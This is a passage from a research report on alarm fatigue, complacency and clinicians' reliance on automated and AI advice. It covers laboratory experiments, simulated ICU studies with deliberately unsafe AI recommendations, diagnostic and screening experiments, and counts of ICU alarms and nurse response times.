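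The experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues varied the two predictive values separately. Students looked for a digit in blurred images, each marked with a red cue for "digit present" or a green cue for "digit absent". When 95 per cent of the red cues were correct, students treated a green cue as an all-clear. When only 75 per cent of the red cues were correct, they did not, although the green cues were equally accurate. Changing the accuracy of the green cues had no detectable effect on responses to the red ones.

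Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more easily than misses and so trust the whole device less. That can't be the full explanation, because Wiczorek and colleagues showed students a cue with every image and told them whether each answer was right, which made both kinds of error equally visible. Whatever the cause, the result supports the worry in the previous section that removing false alarms could make nurses check patients less when no alarm is sounding.

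### The cry-wolf effect

People who have heard many false alarms respond to later alarms slowly or not at all. Psychologists call this the *cry-wolf effect*. It is narrower than alarm fatigue, which can also result from true alarms that needed no action.

The effect depends on the positive predictive value. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) summarises a 1995 experiment by Getty and colleagues in which people mostly responded quickly when at least 39 per cent of alarms were true and shifted to slow responses when only 25 per cent were. On those figures, the improvement from 8 to 48 per cent in the first section's worked example would move staff from slow to mostly quick responses.

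In Meyer's (2001) *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students judged signals in a simulated production task with the help of a warning light. They partly adapted to how valid the warning was, but kept responding to a worthless one throughout the experiment.

Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 students in a simulated chemical plant. The students calculated and placed orders for chemicals while an alarm system classified containers of the finished product as faulty (red light) or good (green light). In every condition, the system caught 80 per cent of faulty containers and raised a false alarm for 40 per cent of good ones. Manzey and colleagues changed only how common faulty containers were, which varied the positive predictive value between 10 and 90 per cent.

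In their first experiment, students had no way to check whether an alarm was true. When 10 per cent of alarms were true, students eventually responded to about 16 per cent of them. When 70 per cent or more were true, they responded to almost all. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true at most half the time, 16 ignored more than 90 per cent of them. This was sensible under the rules of the game, because students lost the same number of points for a missed fault as for a needless response.

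Students almost stopped ignoring alarms in the second experiment, where they could open an image that showed whether an alarm was true. Each check took about eight seconds away from their other task. They checked most alarms even when nine out of ten were false, and nobody ignored more than nine in ten. Because of the checking, they placed fewer orders, averaging about 61 where at most half the alarms were true, compared with 75 in the first experiment. Nearly doubling the time a check took, to about 14 seconds, made little difference to how they handled alarms.

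When Manzey and colleagues added a third task, students in the 10 per cent condition went back to ignoring most alarms. Nurses can usually check an alarm by looking at the patient. The second experiment suggests that they will keep checking even when a great many alarms are false, and the fourth suggests that they will stop when they have too much else to do.

Wickens and Colcombe found a case where more false alarms helped. Student pilots steered while an imperfect alert warned of aircraft on a collision course. One group of twelve had an alert whose false alarms and misses were equally common. Another twelve had an alert with a lower threshold, which gave four false alarms for every miss. The second group was much better at telling conflicts from harmless traffic (d′ of 3.38 against 1.89) and steered more accurately, but was about a second slower to respond in some conditions.

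Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain such a large gain, and the two groups took part in separate experiments. They also warned against extending the result to rare events. About 70 per cent of the warnings from their false-alarm-prone alert were true, far above both the level at which Getty and colleagues saw responses slow down and the level most ICU monitors achieve. The case for tolerating some false alarms to avoid misses is sound at 70 per cent but may fail when only 10 per cent of warnings are true.

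### When a trusted system fails

Cry-wolf experiments measure how people respond to alarms, whereas complacency concerns whether they keep checking when there is no alarm. In the second experiment with Manzey and colleagues' plant, students checked almost none of the green lights when 98 per cent of them were correct, and about 40 per cent when 93 per cent were correct. With the third task added, they checked only about 9 per cent at the 93 per cent level.

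In the condition with the most trustworthy green light, about 5 containers in 100 were faulty and the system missed one of those five. Students who never checked a green light could not find the missed one. Skipping the check was reasonable under the rules because it saved time for a task that earned points, but it meant *v* was close to zero. An ICU alarm's silence is usually right far more than 98 per cent of the time.

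Manzey and colleagues made green lights more trustworthy by making faults rarer, so they did not test what happens when the alarm itself improves. Their design also changed both predictive values at once, which made it hard to tell whether false alarms reduced people's trust in the system when it gave no alarm. They saw no obvious sign of this and say that the question needs a different experiment.

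In an aviation psychology experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people monitor an automated system while also steering and managing fuel. People caught far fewer of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between high and low. When monitoring was their only task, they caught failures well in both conditions. Constant reliability and a full workload together made people complacent. The same combination could arise in intensive care, where most nurses have a full workload and most alarm upgrades aim for constant reliability.

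Rare failures are even harder to detect. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) gave participants a single failure to find, and those with several tasks often missed it, especially when it came late in the session. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites more recent work in which people monitoring a system that rarely failed got worse at it over time. Nurses work shifts many times longer than any of these sessions, but they do not watch a single display, and moving between patients may keep them more alert than students at a screen.

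People's responses also depend on how much the machine does. A meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues (2014), which pooled earlier experiments, found that more automation improved performance and reduced workload while it worked, but left people worse at coping when it failed. This harm increased most when the machine went from interpreting information to choosing what to do. A sepsis alert that proposes antibiotics recommends an action, so it is riskier in this respect than a monitor alarm that reports low blood pressure.

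### Better advice and less effort

The experiments above show that accurate aids change behaviour, but only a few cases show a better aid producing a worse result. In one, Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, students made the right decision on 98 per cent of alarms when one alarm in ten was true, but on only 82 per cent when seven in ten were. They checked nearly all of the less reliable alarms, but often responded to the more reliable ones without checking and so accepted more false alarms. The equivalent error at the bedside is unnecessary treatment. The 82 per cent figure does not cover patients whom the alarm missed.

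In a field experiment by Dell'Acqua (2022), professional recruiters who received higher-quality AI assessed CVs less carefully and performed worse than those who received a deliberately imperfect version, according to Margondai and colleagues. This experiment is the closest match to Athey and colleagues' theory, and the participants were doing their own kind of work. But the AI helped with the judgement the recruiters were making, whereas a monitor is silent most of the time and leaves the diagnosis to the nurse. A patient can also deteriorate while the nurse attends to something else, a risk the recruiters didn't face with CVs.

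Pooled results suggest that such reversals are uncommon. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, update their 2024 meta-analysis, which combined 370 results from 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. In the 2024 analysis, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but fell 0.23 short of the better of the person or the AI alone. Margondai and colleagues point to one strong pattern in those data. The pair outperformed both by 0.46 when the person was better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better.

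The 2026 update covers generative AI, which produces text or images, and draws on 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier set. As in the earlier set, people working with AI did better than people alone, here by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, here by 0.35. People gained more from AI when it outperformed them, which is the opposite of what we would expect if more accurate aids generally led to worse outcomes. AI agents did the searching and data extraction for the update, with only small human checks on their work.

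Neither meta-analysis provides much evidence about alarms. The update excludes simple predictive models and rule-based aids, a category that includes most ICU alarms. The finding that people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone also matters less in a hospital, because an alarm cannot treat patients by itself. A hospital would want to compare nurses using the new alarm with nurses using the old one, but most of these experiments did not compare a better AI with a worse one.

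Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the 2024 result is too pessimistic because participants had little chance to learn. The typical study was one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave such feedback. In those studies, human–AI pairs scored 0.12 above the better partner alone, compared with 0.17 below in studies without feedback, but neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI explained its advice, with pairs scoring 0.30 above the better partner with feedback and 0.31 below without it. None of the studies deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between them could explain the gap.

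Dixon's students, who caught 95 per cent of the events their aid missed, were shown the correct answer every 30 seconds. On a ward, a nurse often learns within a minute that an alarm was false, but she may never learn that an alarm failed to sound.

### What carries over to a nurse with several patients

The largest difference between these experiments and intensive care is probably that real emergencies are rarer. Half of Dixon's trials contained a failure, and the lowest rate in Manzey's plant was 5 per cent. The worked example in this report assumes 1 per cent of patient-hours, and the rate is even lower for a sepsis alert that makes a new prediction every 15 minutes. Since people find rare failures harder to catch, laboratory estimates of *v* are likely to be too high for intensive care. Telling participants which mistake to expect also raises the estimates.

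Nurses have much more reason to check alarms than Manzey's students did, because a nurse who misses one could lose a patient. Nurses also make fixed observation rounds, which the students did not. The students lost only two points for missing a fault, yet they checked most alarms at a predictive value of 10 per cent. Manzey and colleagues suspect that people dread a miss more than a needless response even when the penalties are equal.

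The time and effort of checking an alarm are harder to compare with intensive care. In the simulated plant, a check took 8 to 14 seconds and always gave the right answer. Going to a patient's bed, examining him and reading back through his chart takes minutes and can leave the nurse unsure. Manzey and colleagues list the certainty of the simulated checks as a limitation of their work, along with the fact that responding to an alarm took only a few clicks. Students may have checked so consistently because checking was quick and easy.

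The effect of workload seems the most likely to transfer to intensive care, since several of these experiments found it with different tasks and it fits what a busy nurse would have to do. Its size there is unknown. A student with three tasks on one screen can see all of them, but a nurse at one bed may not be able to see the other bed.

Each of these experiments also used a single alarm system, whereas an ICU nurse hears monitors, pumps and ventilators from several manufacturers. If people who distrust a device's alarms can also come to distrust its silence, their distrust might also spread from a bad device to a new, accurate one. Nurses would then respond to the new alert more slowly than its accuracy warrants, and would take longer to let it replace their own checks.

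## Experiments with doctors and nurses

Doctors and nurses know far more about patients than the students in the previous section knew about their simulated chemical plant, so they may be better at noticing when a computer is wrong. Experimenters test this by giving clinicians simulated cases with computer advice, some of it deliberately wrong. Nearly all of these experiments test wrong advice, such as an incorrect dose or diagnosis, rather than missing advice, such as an alarm that fails to sound when a patient needs attention. Wrong advice at least gives the clinician something to disagree with.

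### Dosing advice in intensive care

The intensive care experiments are about treating sepsis. When sepsis lowers a patient's blood pressure, doctors give intravenous fluid and *vasopressors*, drugs that raise the pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Doctors with the same information about a patient still choose very different doses, and no study has established which doses are best.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, gave 86 intensive care doctors 16 written cases each and asked them to prescribe both treatments. Each doctor worked through some cases unaided, some with the doses other doctors had chosen, and some with a dose suggested by the AI Clinician, a program that learned from the records of about 17,000 ICU patients. The AI's dose appeared either alone or with a list of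 the patient data that had influenced it most. Compared with doctors who saw the same patient unaided, those who saw the AI's suggestion changed the fluid dose by 90 millilitres an hour on average. Seeing colleagues' doses changed it by 70, which was not a statistically reliable change. The experiment shows that doctors take notice of such advice, but it can't show whether the advice improved their prescriptions, because nobody knows the right dose for these patients.

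*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doctors reject unsafe AI advice. The study used a simulated ICU room with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each of 38 intensive care doctors examined six patients with sepsis, chose doses of two treatments, and only then saw a recommendation on an AI screen. The researchers had invented all the recommendations, making four safe and two clearly unsafe, with far too much or too little of one or both treatments. One unsafe recommendation sharply increased the vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. After seeing each recommendation, the doctors said whether they would stop it if a machine were about to carry it out.

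The doctors stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the safe ones. In some of the remaining unsafe cases, the doctor asked for a senior colleague's opinion, which would probably have exposed the error. Counting those requests, the doctors stopped or escalated 92 per cent of the 76 unsafe recommendations, and about 6 would have gone through unchallenged.

This result is strong evidence against the idea that intensive care doctors simply follow a computer's advice. The participants were the people who would use such software, and they could examine a patient instead of reading a summary. They also paid attention to the unsafe advice. Eye-tracking glasses, which gave usable data for 19 doctors, recorded an average of 960 fixations on the AI screen after an unsafe recommendation and 700 after a safe one. In one unsafe case per doctor, the scripted "nurse" tried up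 to three times to persuade the doctor not to stop the recommendation. Only two doctors, both junior, gave in and let it through.

The simulation made errors easier to catch than they would be on a ward. Festor and colleagues say that because they chose extreme doses, they may have overestimated how often doctors would stop unsafe advice. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, a companion paper, reports that doctors who tried out the cases beforehand agreed with 93 per cent of the safe and unsafe labels. The participants saw one patient at a time, with no time pressure, and had already settled on their own dose. They knew that nobody had yet tested the AI on current patients.

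The doctors' caution also led them to stop some safe advice. Suppose a real system gave unsafe advice one time in 20 instead of one in three, and doctors stopped the same shares of safe and unsafe advice as in the simulation. They would stop about 32 of every 100 recommendations, and only 4 of those would be unsafe. Doctors who often found that the advice they had stopped was safe might become less willing to stop any.

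After seeing unsafe advice, the doctors looked at the patient, monitor and chart no more than they did after safe advice. They had just examined the patient, so they had less reason to look again, but Festor and colleagues saw no sign that the doctors tried to work out why the AI had gone wrong.

Advice that is only somewhat wrong is harder to spot. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) first tested their dosing software on the records of 6,928 patients. Its recommendations scored better than the original doctors' decisions overall, but not in some kinds of complex case, such as patients with abnormal results in many organ systems. The researchers then gave 228 US critical care physicians four to six complex cases each, drawn from real patients. Five sepsis experts had already rated every possible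 treatment without seeing the AI's advice.

Each doctor handled one case unaided and the others with one of three kinds of advice: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or up to three options to avoid. The table shows how often they chose a treatment with the top expert rating.

| Advice | Chose a top-rated treatment | Would have done so by always following the advice |
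|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No type of advice made a statistically reliable difference compared with working unaided. But doctors who saw a single recommendation did far better than they would have by following it, and reliably better than those who saw options to avoid. When the advice was poor, they tended to choose a treatment similar to the recommended one, such as the same fluid plan with a different vasopressor plan. These similar treatments were much more likely to be top-rated than less similar ones. One doctor wrote that the AI "made me spend more time thinking about the patient".

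The same experiment also contains evidence of over-reliance. Doctors who saw the AI's recommendation chose that exact treatment in 26.8 per cent of decisions, compared with 8.0 per cent for unaided doctors, and this increase was not reliably smaller when the recommendation was poor. When the list of options to avoid wrongly included good treatments, the share of doctors choosing one of them fell from 15.5 to 4.1 per cent. The participants were mostly academic physicians who had volunteered for a study about AI, and expert ratings are only a stand-in for patient outcomes. Still, the results suggest that doctors adjust the advice they get, so counting only whether they followed or rejected it misses much of its influence.

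### Wrong diagnoses

A wrong diagnosis can look reasonable to an intensive care doctor who would notice an extreme dose. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) used cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly cannot keep up with the body's needs. The condition is common in intensive care, but the participants worked on general hospital wards. They were 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, according to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors. They read nine cases and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term narrowing of the airways.

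According to Patient Safety Learning's summary of the paper (2023), clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations. It fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model, one whose errors followed a pattern. On these figures, the net gain in accuracy would be roughly zero if about 28 per cent of the predictions came from the biased model.

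Other researchers have asked whether training in the use of AI protects doctors from over-relying on it. *Trust or Verify?* (2025) is the registered protocol of a trial designed to measure how far doctors over-rely on ChatGPT. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, describes the result. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and they could choose whether to consult ChatGPT. For one group, ChatGPT's suggestions contained deliberate, clinically serious errors in half the written cases, and that group reasoned less accurately than the other. The newsletter AI-Rx gives the other group's score as 84.9 per cent and the difference as 14 percentage points.

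Training evidently didn't make these doctors immune to wrong advice. The trial cannot show whether the training helped, because it included no untrained doctors. It compared wrong advice with unaltered advice from the model, so it also doesn't show how the doctors would have done with no advice.

The largest drop was in mammography, the X-ray screening for breast cancer. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

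| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Sánchez cautions that the share of wrong suggestions was far higher than in clinical use and that no patient depended on the ratings. The experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead expert readers, but not how often this happens in routine screening.

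Festor's doctors mostly rejected wrong advice, while Dratsch's radiologists mostly went along with it, probably in part because the errors were easier to spot in Festor's study. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education and AI, reports that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify. Doctors can check a dangerous vasopressor dose against a number on the monitor, but radiologists may have nothing comparable to check a suspicion rating that is one step too low. Festor's doctors, unlike Dratsch's radiologists, had also committed to a dose before they saw the advice.

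People may also defer to advice whether or not it comes from a computer. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. A false all-clear from a senior colleague might mislead a nurse as much as one from a sepsis alert, although software can repeat the same mistake in thousands of patients.

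### Experience and explanations

Dratsch's figures suggest that experience helps clinicians resist wrong advice, though the most experienced radiologists still lost more than a third of their accuracy. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, also suggests that experience helps. Trainees at the higher level had about a tenth the odds of following wrong advice that the others had. But the group was small and read written descriptions instead of images.

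In intensive care, experience made less difference. Nagendran and colleagues concluded that neither years of practice nor attitude to AI predicted how closely doctors kept to the AI's doses. In Festor's simulation, junior doctors, with less than five years in intensive care, stopped 79 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and senior doctors stopped 83 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The junior doctors asked for a second opinion far more often, 70 per cent of the time compared with 28 per cent. Junior doctors either stopped or sought a second opinion on 94 per cent of the unsafe recommendations, and senior doctors did so for 91 per cent.

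Experience probably protects more against a machine's errors in mammography because there is a right answer, which experts learn to see. Doctors at every level disagree about sepsis doses, so a senior doctor can be less sure that the machine is wrong. The juniors' safety in the simulation also depended on having someone to ask. Festor and colleagues suggest that some tools may suit junior doctors only where senior advice is available, and on many units that advice is hardest to arrange at night.

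Developers often propose explanations as a protection against wrong advice, on the reasoning that a doctor who can see why the software reached its conclusion can judge whether to believe it. These experiments offer little support for this:

- Nagendran's doctors changed their doses by about the same amount with and without an explanation. Those who called the explanations useful did not follow the explained advice more closely, and some commented that the listed reasons made no physiological sense.
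- Festor's doctors looked at the explanations no more often when the advice was unsafe.
- Explanations did not undo the harm from Jabbour's biased model.
- In an experiment described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5 per cent accuracy alone, 87.7 per cent with AI and 88.5 per cent with AI plus explanations. The last step was not a reliable improvement.

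Most of these explanations were simple, such as a list of influential measurements or a highlighted area of an image, and better ones might help more. However, an explanation shows the doctor what the software detected, and the danger often comes from something it missed. When no alarm sounds, the doctor usually gets no explanation.

### Silence

The most direct test of how a missing alert affects clinicians comes from breast screening. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten readers from the UK's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Their median sensitivity on the cancers that the AI had failed to flag was 71 per cent without the AI and 39 per cent with it. The readers also searched the images differently when the AI was wrong.

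In the formula for *D*, *v* fell from 0.71 to 0.39. These were professionals doing their own job, and with an aid to rely on they found little more than half as many of the cancers it missed. Whether this drop outweighs the benefit of the prompts depends on how often the aid misses a cancer. If it flags 90 of 100 cancers, readers miss about three more of the other ten, so they find more cancers overall if the prompts help them find at least four more of the 90. If it flags only 70, readers miss nearly ten more of the other 30, so the prompts have to help them find at least ten more of the 70.

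The study had only ten readers, and its designers deliberately included many more AI errors than readers meet in practice. That could have exaggerated the effect, or reduced it if readers noticed the errors and trusted the prompts less. Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs confirmation. The prompts may well be worthwhile in routine screening, since AI-supported reading found more cancers than standard reading in a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women that he also reviews.

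Alberdi and colleagues, who studied the older breast-screening aid, found that readers relied on its silence more than usual when a cancer was hard to see and they had little else to go on. They add that an aid that helps on average can still shift risk from one group of patients to another, because patients whose disease it tends to miss are examined less carefully than before. In an ICU, the patients put at greater risk would be those who deteriorate without crossing any alarm limit.

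An obvious remedy is to have clinicians record an opinion before they see the computer's, as Festor's doctors did. Alberdi and colleagues warn that this may not work for missed cancers, because the extra step takes time, which can make the search less thorough, and readers may still hesitate to act without a prompt. The remedy is even harder to apply to a bedside alarm. A nurse can't record her opinion before the alarm fails to sound, because she wouldn't notice when that happened.

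A recent experiment in emergency medicine, which tested only correct advice, shows that doctors can also give a machine's advice too little weight. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, showed 231 doctors in Turkish emergency departments 20 chest X-rays, first alone and then with markings from AI software. Half the X-rays showed a pneumothorax, which is air trapped around the lung that can make it collapse. In 339 answers about subtle cases, the doctors initially missed the pneumothorax. After the software marked it, they decided to order a CT scan, which gives a more detailed image, in 211 of these (62 per cent).

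In the other 38 per cent, the doctors ordered no scan although the software had marked a real pneumothorax. The figures are rough because about 30 per cent of all the answers in the survey contradicted each other. The software also left the normal X-rays unmarked, and whenever it marked nothing, it was correct. Cırıl and colleagues point out that their experiment does not test how doctors behave when the software is wrong.

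The three intensive care experiments also don't test how doctors respond when the software gives no alert. In all three, doctors started with a patient who needed a treatment decision, and whenever they were shown the software's output, it contained advice. No doctor had to notice one patient getting worse while busy with another. All the participants were doctors, but it is mainly nurses who watch patients between doctors' visits. The only nurses in these clinical experiments were the nurse practitioners in Jabbour's sample, who were making diagnoses rather than monitoring patients.

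A closer test would put nurses in charge of several simulated patients, with an alarm that works well for hours and then misses a deterioration. Researchers would compare how soon these nurses and a group with a less accurate alarm noticed the deterioration.

### Loss of skill after routine use

Clinicians who work with an aid for months might also get worse at the task without it, as Bainbridge predicted for industrial operators. Sánchez found direct evidence of this in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). It took place at four Polish centres that perform colonoscopies, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The centres had introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, but they still did some colonoscopies without it.

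Budzyń and colleagues compared these unaided colonoscopies in the three months before and the three months after the AI was introduced. Nineteen experienced doctors performed 1,443 of them. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after, a fall of about a fifth. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other measured differences.

This was an observational study, so nobody assigned patients or doctors at random. Sánchez notes that a seasonal change, a longer-term trend or a different mix of patients could also explain the fall. For example, if doctors had come to use the AI mainly for patients with a higher risk of adenomas, the unaided colonoscopies would have found fewer with no change in anyone's skill. Three months is also too short to show whether a loss lasts. The study also doesn't show whether the doctors had become less able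 to spot adenomas or were looking less carefully.

In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez also cites, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8 per cent of patients with AI support and 40.4 per cent without it. A loss of unaided skill would therefore matter mainly when the aid is absent. A colonoscopy centre can keep its AI on for every patient, but no ICU alarm covers every emergency, so ICU nurses need their unaided skill even when all the equipment is working.

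## Alarm counts, response times and alarm reduction in hospitals

Simulations mostly leave out the conditions in which ward nurses answer alarms, such as a second patient, a relative at the bedside and a twelve-hour shift. Researchers have counted alarms on wards and filmed how nurses respond. The counts leave little doubt that most monitor alarms are useless. The films show that nurses often take many minutes to respond, either because alarms have fatigued them or because they know which ones can wait.

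### A month of alarms in five ICUs

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues stored every monitor alarm from the five adult ICUs at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), during March 2013. The units had 77 beds and treated 461 patients that month.

The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. About 1.15 million concerned the heart's rhythm, 610,000 a vital sign outside its limits and 790,000 a technical problem. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 a day for each occupied bed. That is about one every eight minutes. A nurse with two patients would hear an alarm from one of them about every four minutes, in addition to the alarms from other nurses' patients.

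Four nurses with doctorates judged whether each of the 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm was true. They could see seven *leads*, which are views of the heart's electrical activity from different angles, and often a blood pressure or oxygen trace. They counted an alarm for asystole, meaning that the heart has stopped beating, as true if the pressure in the artery fell to near zero at the same moment or if the patient's record showed a cardiac arrest. They counted it as false if any lead showed a heartbeat. Two judges rated each of 300 randomly chosen alarms and agreed on 95 per cent.

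| Alarm | Number | False |
|---|---|---|
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 792 | 67% |
| Ventricular fibrillation (the heart quivers and pumps no blood) | 158 | 32% |
| Ventricular tachycardia (a fast rhythm from the lower chambers) | 3,861 | 87% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm (a slower version of the same) | 4,361 | 95% |
| Pause of three seconds | 2,239 | 88% |
| Ventricular bradycardia (a very slow rhythm from the lower chambers) | 1,260 | 97% |
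| All six | 12,671 | 89% |

The positive predictive value was therefore about 11 per cent, well below the 25 per cent at which people in Getty and colleagues' laboratory experiment began responding slowly. A single patient produced 45 per cent of these alarms, but even if all of that patient's alarms were false, so were about 80 per cent of the other patients' alarms.

The 89 per cent applies only to these six rhythm alarms, about one in 200 of the month's alarms. Drew and colleagues did not judge the vital-sign alarms, which are more often true but non-actionable. They also looked only at moments when an alarm had gone off, so they could not count the emergencies the monitors missed.

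### Why the monitors were wrong

Loose or dried-out electrodes were a minor cause, as only 9 per cent of the false alarms came with a poor signal. The software's use of the signal mattered more. In 91 per cent of the false asystole alarms, at least one lead showed a visible heartbeat, so software that used all seven leads could have avoided most of them. Movement also caused false alarms. A patient brushing his teeth with his right hand can disturb six leads in a way that looks like a deadly rhythm, and the bedside screen, which displayed only two leads, often left out the one clean lead.

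Staff caused other alarms by leaving the default settings in place. One patient had persistent atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, with a heart rate averaging 130 to 135. Nobody raised the upper alarm limit of 130, and the monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. The monitors also needed a special mode to recognise pacemakers, but staff had switched it on for only a third of patients with pacemakers.

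Some alarms were true but required no treatment. Excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, Drew and colleagues found 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia. Only 12 of the episodes lasted 30 seconds or more, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening. They occurred in six patients, five of whom died, including three with do-not-resuscitate orders.

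A monitor that waited 30 seconds before sounding would remove 93 per cent of the true ventricular tachycardia alarms, but it would also sound half a minute late for each of those 12 emergencies. A ten-second wait would have removed 85 per cent. Alarms for accelerated ventricular rhythm did not involve this trade-off, because the rhythm needs no treatment and none of the 4,361 alarms accompanied a cardiac arrest. UCSF silenced them and expected to have more than 4,000 fewer audible alarms a month.

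### Other devices and other departments

Drew and colleagues counted only monitor alarms. Bridi, Louro and da Silva (2014), in *Clinical Alarms in intensive care*, counted alarms from all equipment during 40 hours of observation in a Brazilian coronary care unit. Monitors produced 227 of the 426 alarms. The other 199 came from infusion pumps, dialysis pumps, ventilators and balloon pumps that support the heart. In the neonatal unit described in *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, monitors produced 75 per cent of the audible alarms. A hospital that improves only its monitors may therefore leave between a quarter and nearly half of its alarms unchanged.

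In a more recent study, *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) recorded 396,011 monitor alarms in the emergency departments of three Swedish hospitals. Alarms occurred on average every 30 seconds at the two larger hospitals and every two minutes at the rural one. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a low-severity one.

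Staff confirmed alarms slightly more slowly when alarms were more frequent. Each extra second of delay corresponded to 128 more alarms an hour for high-severity alarms and about five more for low-severity alarms. Staff can confirm an alarm without going to the patient, so the delay in reaching the patient could be longer and could depend more on the alarm load.

### Filming the response

Researchers have to watch the room to measure whether anyone goes to the patient. For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues mounted up to six small cameras in a patient's room at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. The cameras filmed the monitor, the child and every door and window through which staff could look in. The 40 sessions covered 36 nurses over 210 hours. Half of the sessions were with children in intensive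 care who had heart or lung failure, and half were on a general ward.

A research assistant and then a doctor reviewed the alarms. An alarm was actionable if it led to treatment or a consultation at the bedside, or if it should have done so but staff missed or misread it. This definition includes wrongly ignored alarms, which the Berlin rules for labelling old records miss. In intensive care, 12.9 per cent of alarms about the child's condition were actionable, compared with 1.0 per cent on the ward.

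Bonafide and colleagues measured response time from the start of the alarm until the nurse entered the room or looked in. They analysed only alarms that sounded while no clinician was in the room and that might have signalled danger. They compared the response times with the number of non-actionable alarms the same child had set off in the previous two hours.

| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | ICU: half answered within | ICU: 90% answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: 90% answered within |
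|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 18.6 min | 9.8 min | 25.0 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 22.5 min | 11.6 min | 44.6 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 32.0 min | 8.3 min | 63.8 min |

In intensive care, the typical response was ten times slower after 80 or more useless alarms than after fewer than 30. On the ward, the typical response time hardly changed, but the slowest responses became much slower, and some alarms went unanswered for about an hour.

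Alarm fatigue would produce this link, but the intensive care result for the children whose monitors had alarmed most rests on only 27 alarms. The sample was also too small to adjust for other differences between nurses or children. All the filming took place on weekdays between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. The nurses knew about the cameras, though only four of the 36 said they had responded faster because of them.

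Bonafide and colleagues knew of only one earlier study that had linked alarm numbers to response times. In that study, Voepel-Lewis and colleagues (2013) used time stamps from a notification system on a general ward for adults recovering from orthopaedic surgery. Nurses took longer to answer low-oxygen alarms from the quarter of patients with the most alarms than from the other patients.

### Fatigue or good judgement?

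Both studies compare patients who set off many alarms with patients who set off few, and these groups differ in other ways. A nurse may have learned that a particular child's monitor sounds whenever he kicks. She might then ignore that monitor because of what she knows about the child, without being any slower to answer other patients' alarms.

Bonafide's group went on to film 38 nurses caring for 100 children on a medical unit of the same hospital, for 551 hours in 2014 and 2015. This time they could take several factors into account at once. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), a news report on the study, the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours no longer affected response time. The adjusted median was 10.4 minutes, and other things moved it a great deal:

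| Circumstance | Median response | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 min | 10.4 min for other alarms |
| Nurse has one patient | 3.5 min | 10.6 min with more than two |
| Nurse has under a year's experience | 4.4 min | 8.8 min with a year or more |
| Child is under the complex care service | 5.3 min | 11.1 min for other children |
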